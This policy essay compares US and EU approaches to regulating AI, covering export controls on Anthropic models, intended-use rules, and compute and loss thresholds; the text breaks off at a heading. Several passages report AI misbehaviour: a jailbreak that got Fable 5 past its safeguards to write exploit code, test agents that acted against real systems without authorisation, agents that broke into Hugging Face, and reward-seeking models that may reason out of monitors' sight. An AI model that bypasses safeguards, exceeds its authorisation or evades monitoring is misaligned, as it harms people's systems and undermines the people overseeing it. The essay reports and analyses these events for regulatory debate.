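The United States has no general federal AI statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed several agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence for new models.

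The order's trigger is a demonstrated capability in one field, so it avoids using compute as a proxy for every danger at once. Because the threshold is classified, a developer also can't easily tune a model to score just below it, as rifle makers could with ATF's public checklist. But developers can't work out their own status without asking the government. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the scheme's framework in August without publishing it. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

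On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered its own foreign employees too. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

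Lutnick relied on export law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two sources of authority in the letter. One is a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered both applications novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and since 2009 its published opinions had said that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have granted Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

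The regulation on military intelligence covers particular users and uses, but Lutnick applied it to two named products and to every foreigner. Access to Fable 5 therefore required a licence for a Canadian lawyer as well as for a Russian spy. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit when the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

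### Why Commerce singled out two models

In the letter, Lutnick gave as his reason the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain why the risk was greater for these models than for others. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which also drew on a copy of the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

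Other explanations came from outside the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced this to a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gave a different reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the letter's legal ground better than the jailbreak does, but the government has not publicly said which account is right.

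The jailbreak is weak evidence for singling out Fable 5 if Anthropic's tests were sound. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claims were specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

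The government could have made a better argument. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. They differed in that Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while a small group of trusted organisations had Mythos 5 with fewer. Even a harmless bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore be a warning that the public might gain access to the stronger abilities. Officials may have had this argument from latent capability in mind, but they did not publish it or show that they had tested rival models against the same standard.

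Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability of concern was unique to these models and whether the Commerce Department had evaluated others in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler said that a different part of the department assesses models, and that other agencies had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

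Commerce restored access for approved users first, then for the public. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed restricted for longer because anyone could buy it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls after an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and had trained a new filter against the reported bypass, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. Both models were available again on 1 July.

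The episode resembles the suspension of Gun South's rifles in 1989. Officials stopped Fable 5 three days after launch, although a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested it with the company and approved its release. In Gun South's case, however, a statute named the standard the rifles had to meet. Lutnick's June 30 letter, as Spencer Fane describes it, allows Commerce to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to a hearing or an appeal.

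This power also gives firms reason to think that declining to take part in the voluntary scheme is risky, though they may still decline. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the order's path. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the political left.

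A statute could replace this arrangement. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could displace the California, New York and Colorado triggers.

### The case for regulating uses

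Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for use-based rules in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Older AI systems that score loan applicants or screen tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person. They raise the same concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. The concerns a general-purpose model raises depend on the task. They may include unsuitable content in children's stories, invented citations or leaked client secrets in legal documents, and security flaws in code.

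A rule for the model as a whole must therefore leave out the details that make each use worrying. It can rely only on technical facts such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but don't correspond to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. They want regulators to focus on use cases and impacts and to use technical proxies sparingly.

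In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he argued that it would make little sense to hold its maker responsible for all of them. He was opposing California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

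A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. It mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have made them take specific precautions and be able to shut a model down. A crude threshold is easier to accept when it triggers milder duties, because wrongly making a firm write a report does far less damage than wrongly forbidding it to sell a product.

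Another argument concerns what governments can enforce. The policy writer Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain American laboratories and should govern how people deploy AI within their borders. A related argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that developers will extend them worldwide because separate versions cost too much. Leicht's argument is persuasive for small markets, but it does not bear on whether the United States, where many of the developers are, should regulate models.

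Wang and colleagues' argument is weaker against a narrow capability rule. They are right that no single risk is common to everything a model does, but a regulator can choose one dangerous ability and test for it. The June executive order did this with hacking. Its benchmark has a definite objective and doesn't measure unrelated abilities, such as writing children's stories.

### The case for regulating capable models

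Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most advanced models need rules because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and copies can spread. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, for example, nobody can recall them, and a law that applies only when someone misuses the model comes too late to prevent the misuse.

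Schwab and colleagues add that training sets a model's abilities, which every product built on the model inherits. Because one model serves many purposes, a regulator cannot see the full range of those abilities from any single application. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety training, yet the images may appear in any country the model reaches. A regulator who inspects one application at a time would have to find and fix the same fault in each.

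Some harm also occurs before a model has any declared use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers described AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A rule based on a product's purpose or a customer's use would not have applied, because there was no product and no customer. The incidents support imposing duties during development, but they also show that testing a capability can cause harm.

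Supporters of use-based rules can answer that hacking is already a crime whatever tool the hacker uses. The June order itself directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who break into computers with AI. Prosecution works against offenders within reach of American police, but it gives little protection against a foreign intelligence service, the danger Lutnick cited. It is also easier for officials to supervise the developers, who control a small number of advanced models, than to police everyone with an account who may misuse one.

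Anthropic accepts government control in principle but objects to how Commerce used that power. It wrote in a June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Its support deserves some weight because the rule would bind it, but a company that already tests extensively would also bear the burden more easily than a smaller competitor. The main practical difficulty is that officials must identify the dangerous models, and compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

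Wang and colleagues propose instead to regulate the whole chain of steps that leads from a model to a particular harm. How well this works depends on the harm. Someone who obtains instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill, and suppliers can refuse to sell to them. An employer that uses a model to reject applicants can be made to explain and reverse the decision. Hacking has fewer steps where anyone can intervene, since a model that finds a software flaw may also write the code to exploit it and, working as an agent, run that code. The case for a capability trigger is therefore much stronger for hacking than for hiring.

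## Can a developer escape a purpose-based rule by what it declares?

An importer who wants to sell a foreign rifle in the United States must claim a sporting purpose and convince ATF that the claim is true. A firm that sells AI in the European Union has the opposite incentive, because the AI Act imposes duties on systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment. The firm gains by keeping that purpose out of its documents.

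A provider can keep a system out of the high-risk category by describing its intended purpose so that it includes no listed use, or by admitting a listed use and relying on the exemption in Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover both routes. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, but had not issued a final version by early December. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

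### When a listed system is exempt

Article 6(3) contains four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The table gives examples from the draft.

| Condition | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
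| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Comparing hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending an outcome for the claim |

The recruiter example fails because evaluating people's characteristics counts as profiling.

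The European Commission wants providers and authorities to read these conditions narrowly. A provider can't qualify just by requiring a person to approve the output, because human review does not change what the system is for. It also can't qualify by splitting a hiring tool into modules that each perform a procedural task. If the modules together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would classify them as one system, and it would do the same with AI agents that work together.

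A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, where customers can look it up. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration in the Digital Omnibus, but its draft guidelines still require it. A provider that says its product is not meant for hiring has no exemption to document or register. An authority would have to find that product on its own, so describing a product narrowly is a safer way to escape the rule than claiming the exemption.

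A firm with a plausible argument risks fairly little by choosing the lower-risk category and waiting for the authority to object. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a provider that corrects a wrong classification by the authority's deadline is fined only if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Is a line in the terms of service enough?

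General chatbots are the hardest case, because a provider can market one for almost everything and then forbid the regulated uses in a document that few customers read. The European Commission tries to prevent this. If a provider's materials present a system as applicable across "a generality of contexts and functions" and do not consistently limit it, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system is capable of those uses and people can be expected to try them. A ban in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the banned use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

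Suppose the developer of the imaginary writing chatbot forbids using it for recruitment in its terms of service. The ban does not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category if the developer's website shows it ranking CVs. But if every document describes a writing aid and excludes recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk, although it can rank CVs just as well.

It is unclear whether a developer escapes the rule if it advertises an assistant for any kind of office work, never mentions recruitment, and bans that use only in its terms of service. The call for consistent limits suggests that it does not. But the draft's explicit warning about terms of service concerns providers whose presentation promotes the use or provides for it, and this developer could argue that its presentation does neither.

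The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as effectively presuming that a broadly marketed system is high-risk, and warns that the standard for rebutting this "may set a high bar". It notes that many developers of general-purpose AI openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. To avoid the high-risk classification, they would have to stop advertising to those customers. That would hurt them, but much less than removing the ability would, and customers who already know what a chatbot can do don't need the advertisement.

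The Commission's position also has a legal weakness. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use *outside* the intended purpose, yet the Commission treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as part of that purpose. Its best defence is that hardly anything counts as misuse once a provider has offered the product for everything. This defence works against providers that market broadly, but it would not work against one that had consistently excluded the use, and the draft does not try to cover that provider.

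Legislators can cover foreseeable misuse directly. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people, and both negotiating texts extended the ban to tools whose functions and weak safeguards made such misuse foreseeable. For high-risk systems, legislators stayed closer to the provider's own account of the system's purpose. One of the regulation's recitals makes a component's safety function depend on the purpose the provider has determined. A provider challenging the guidelines in court could point to this contrast.

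So a single line in the terms of service is probably not enough, but a consistent set of documents is.

### Passing the duties to the customer

When a provider succeeds in excluding a use, the duties for that use can pass to somebody else. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a firm that changes an ordinary system's purpose to one listed as high-risk is treated as the provider of that system. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on the duties of an AI developer, including documenting the system and assessing whether it conforms to the Act. The original developer is no longer responsible for that system.

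The original developer normally has to help. Since July 2026 its help must include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, where relevant. But it does not have to provide any of this if it "clearly specified" that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

One exclusion therefore keeps a developer out of the high-risk category and removes its duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. The employer then has a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them. It may still get some, since developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build on them, and Article 25 requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what they will share. The text does not specify how that agreement would work when the supplier has forbidden the use.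 The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

There is a good argument for moving the duties to the employer, because it chose to use the chatbot for hiring and controls how it does so, while a developer that honestly forbade the use may not know about it. But this moves responsibility from a few large companies that can test a model to thousands of customers that mostly can't. A recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to realise that the employer may have become an AI provider. It also isn't clear that such casual use "modifies" the product's intended purpose, and if it doesn't, nobody has the provider's duties.

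### What New York employers did

Europe's rules for hiring software do not apply yet, but since July 2023 New York City has let employers judge for themselves whether a similar law covers them. Local Law 144 forbids an employer to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also notify applicants.

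The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can therefore avoid the law by deciding that its recruiters treat the software's score as one factor among several.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study could not establish how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law, because it is impossible to tell from the outside whether an employer did not use such software, decided that its software fell outside the definition, or ignored the rule. The count is strong evidence that the public cannot tell whether the law is working, but weaker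 evidence of deliberate evasion.

An official audit came closer to measuring violations. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported on how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared not to comply, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three-quarters never reached the right office.

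Complaints are a poor way to enforce a rule like this, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. Employers who stay silent save the cost of an audit and also avoid publishing results that could help a rejected applicant sue if they show that the tool favours one group.

The EU's rules would stop some of this. Human involvement does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category, and a provider that claims the exemption has to register the system. New York's employers publish nothing when they decide the law doesn't apply. But the European register would not list a general chatbot whose provider had excluded hiring from its intended uses, so an authority looking for employers that use it for hiring anyway would start with about as little information as New York's officials had.

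### Objective intent at the Food and Drug Administration

The main remedy for a convenient declaration is to look for objective intent, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long done with medical devices. Under its intended-use rule, 21 CFR 801.4, the evidence can include a product's advertising, design and distribution, and what the firm's sales staff tell customers.

The case of a sinus implant called the Stratus shows that a product's design can undermine its declared use. The FDA had cleared the device, made by Acclarent, as a spacer to hold a sinus opening apart and deliver salt water. Prosecutors presented evidence that Acclarent had developed and sold it to release a steroid. In 2016 a jury convicted two executives, William Facteau and Patrick Fabian, of misdemeanours for distributing the device for a use the FDA hadn't authorised. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions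 in 2023, rejecting their argument that the First Amendment barred prosecutors from using truthful sales talk as evidence of the company's intent.

With both the Stratus and the SAR8 "Sporter", officials looked past the maker's name for the product to its design. This approach can be slow and difficult. In the Stratus case, prosecutors needed internal documents and witnesses, and the appeal ended more than seven years after the verdict.

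The hardest question has been what follows when a manufacturer merely *knows* that people use its product in an unauthorised way. An older version of the rule required a manufacturer that knew this to provide labelling for the additional use. Doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for other conditions, so on a literal reading, a manufacturer that learned of this would have had to label the device for a use it had no permission to promote.

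The FDA proposed deleting that sentence in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a final rule that instead told officials to consider the totality of the evidence. Drug and device companies objected that this would still let the agency rely on what they knew about how their products were used, and might discourage them from discussing real medical practice with doctors. The FDA postponed the change and in 2021 replaced it with the present rule, under which a company's knowledge of how doctors use its device is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use.

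This protection covers only health professionals' use of devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from the usual review before sale. A developer cannot rely on it when patients ask for a diagnosis from a general chatbot that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted.

The developer can instead rely on *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), in which campaigners wanted the FDA to regulate cigarettes as drugs because smokers used them for the effects of nicotine. The federal appeals court in Washington held that consumer use alone could establish the seller's intent only if consumers used the product almost exclusively for that purpose. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that a little over 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned health care. A very large number of people use the chatbot this way, but health care is a small share of its total use, so that use could not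 by itself make it a medical device. Officials would also need evidence from its design or marketing.

### Medical advice with a disclaimer

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must be meant for health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA took the view that software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the professional has no time for a review.

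Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general models would stay within those limits. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria, told them to keep to the permitted kind of support, and asked for help in a range of clinical scenarios. Both models kept to it in the preventive care scenarios. In the emergency scenarios, all of GPT-4's responses and about half of Llama-3's were the kind of advice the FDA would expect from a regulated device.

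The study shows that a written instruction, even one inside the prompt, did not reliably confine a general model to an exempt use. A disclaimer in the terms of service is weaker still, because it is not part of the model's input. The study covered two models that newer ones have since replaced, and the researchers themselves judged which answers were device-like. It did not test whether the advice was good or show that either developer intended its model for emergency medicine.

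Developers have also become less consistent about their disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to models and measured the share of answers that warned users not to rely on them as medical advice. The share fell from 26 per cent for 2022 models to about 1 per cent for 2025 models. An official weighing all the evidence of intent could fairly ask why a company that disclaims medical use in its terms has let the warning disappear from its models' answers.

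The FDA has applied its rule more strictly at some times than at others. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop described the feature as a wellness tool. The agency replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so what the feature did mattered more than how Whoop described it.

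Six months later the FDA relaxed its guidance. A wristband that estimates blood pressure could now count as a wellness product if its maker limited it to wellness uses and met other conditions. The agency would also no longer object to decision software that gave professionals a single recommendation when only one was clinically appropriate. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the changes, said that software that simply provides information did not need FDA regulation.

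These changes gave declared purpose more weight again, and health chatbots benefit most. Congress's exemption covers only software for professionals, so a chatbot for patients stays unregulated only if it isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same week as the new guidance. OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records to it but states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Under the intended-use rule, officials could treat the connection to medical records as evidence against that statement. Whether they will is largely a policy choice, much as ATF's view of combat shooting was in 1982 and 1984.

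### Old escapes and new ones

Several of these manoeuvres resemble ones used in the gun trade. With both the medical disclaimer and the stabilising brace, the maker names a permitted use, the product works just as well for a restricted one, and the customer chooses between them in private. Dividing a hiring tool into harmless modules is similar to shipping a revolver in pieces, although the European answer is better than the American one. The Commission would look at what the assembled parts do, while the American limit on imported rifle parts depends on how many came from abroad.

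Century Arms fitted Romanian rifles for large magazines after they were imported, which is roughly what an employer does when it turns a writing aid into a recruiting tool. The gun law and the AI law both place duties on whoever makes the conversion. But Century was a company with a workshop and a federal licence, and officials knew where to find it. Anyone with an account can convert a chatbot by typing a request, which leaves the product looking the same.

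Gun importers and AI providers can also escape new rules by acting early. Importers rushed to apply for permits in late 1997, before the rules could change. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission notes, however, that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider can therefore gain by launching early and then avoiding major redesigns, though this is harder with software that changes every few weeks than with a rifle.

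AI providers also have ways to escape a purpose-based rule that gun importers lacked. Foreign factories had to remove parts from their rifles or add weight to their pistols, changes that buyers could see, but an AI provider can change its legal position by editing documents without changing the product. It can also use those documents to shift legal duties to its customers. Gun importers could not do this at the border, because ATF ruled on the importer's own application.

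The two regimes also treat silence about purpose differently. The United States bars imports of rifles with no recognised sporting use, so an importer who says nothing about purpose is refused. An AI system with no listed purpose falls outside the EU's high-risk duties, so a provider who doesn't mention hiring avoids them unless officials can show that the system has a listed purpose. The Commission's treatment of broad marketing partly reverses this default, because a provider that wants to avoid the duties must now state limits on the system's use. This is probably the most useful change a regulator can make while keeping a purpose-based rule, since it makes vague documents count against the firm that wrote them.

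Capability rules do not remove the need to trust firms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties for advanced models rest on providers' own declarations. They want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. But an inspector with access to a developer's records can prove that it misreported its training compute, because the training has already happened. A declaration such as "not for recruitment" describes what the developer wants, and proving it false takes the kind of evidence that prosecutors needed for the Stratus.

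## Can an AI model's capability be measured well enough to decide its legal status?

An inspector can use a developer's records to establish how many operations went into training a model. That count is useful to a regulator only if it tracks what the model can do, and in late 2026 Anthropic published evidence that it often doesn't. Developers have suggested judging models by how well they predict text or how they perform in tests. Both measures reflect ability better than compute does, but they are harder for outsiders to check, and the result can depend on who measures.

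### Training compute

Legislators have favoured compute because it is easy to count and developers can estimate it before training starts. Total compute is the number of chips, times the useful operations each completes per second, times the seconds of training. With 20,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer reaches 5 × 10^25 operations in about 72 days. An auditor can later compare the developer's figure with purchase and electricity records. Wang and colleagues generally distrust technical proxies, but they accept that compute is easy to verify and lets officials act before anyone releases a harmful model.

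For several years compute was also a fair guide to ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model from OpenAI was roughly a hundred times larger than the last until 2025. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI seemed to think its big new model, GPT-4.5, was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 came out that summer without the usual hundredfold increase.

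The strongest evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had used far fewer. Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note from Mollick reproduced in Willison (2025).

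Kaplan's explanation is that better training methods now account for most of the growth in ability. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Researchers would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data, but a law that measures each training run separately doesn't count that compute.

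The word "most" allows a milder reading. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the original poster noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold catches the strongest Claude models but still misses others that were more capable than every earlier model.

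Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Under a 10^26 threshold, as in California, the developer has no obligations, even if the model is better at hacking than any other on the market. Under a 10^25 threshold, as in Europe, the same model is at five times the limit. On the 72-day schedule above, the developer would cross that threshold after about two weeks. A rival with less efficient methods might need 1.2 × 10^26 operations to produce an equally capable model, and the higher threshold would then cover only the rival.

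Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

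A lower threshold would cover both developers in the example, but only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, matching the 5 × 10^25 model would take only about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. After a second such improvement, it would take 5.6 × 10^24, which is below the lower threshold too. Nesov guesses the methods that became available in 2026 amount to about one such improvement. Legislators therefore can't solve the problem by setting the threshold once.

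### How well a model predicts text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the developer's software rewards good results.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Testers give the model text it has not seen, record the probability it assigned to each word that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely words.

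On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits on loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text. A Chinese account of the debate, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the other advantages he claims for loss. It reduces broad ability to a single number, doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may bring new risks.

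Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. A legislature would have to settle all three questions before using the measure.

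Loss improves on compute as a measure of capability in one respect, because better pretraining methods lower loss even when the number of operations stays the same. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

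| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 for OpenAI's models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Scores rose by more than 10 points across the three Claude models with no visible change in loss. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so scores are not strictly comparable between the two companies. This does not weaken the objection, which relies only on comparisons within one company.

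Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures are not comparable because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, each company measured loss on different text. A loss of 0.28 for Claude against 0.90 for GPT-4o therefore does not mean that Claude predicts text better. OpenAI used its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat its measurement. A regulator would need to test all models on the same text and keep that text secret so that no developer could train on it.

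Loss is also easy to game. A developer that wants a higher loss to stay on the permitted side of a limit can get one through ordinary choices about how it trains and measures the base model, without weakening the finished product. Customers never see the base model, so a poor result does the company no harm. Rifle makers could drop bayonet mounts at little cost for much the same reason. Kaplan argues that a measure of the finished model's ability is harder to distort, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

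The relation between loss and ability also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The capability index did not speed up as much. If a regulator had set a limit 0.05 below the best model's loss, developers would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate and under four months at the new one.

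Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger base models misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested. But models with lower loss are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. These arguments matter most for a hard limit on development, since a company has much less reason to reorganise its training to avoid filing a report.

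### Test scores depend on the tester

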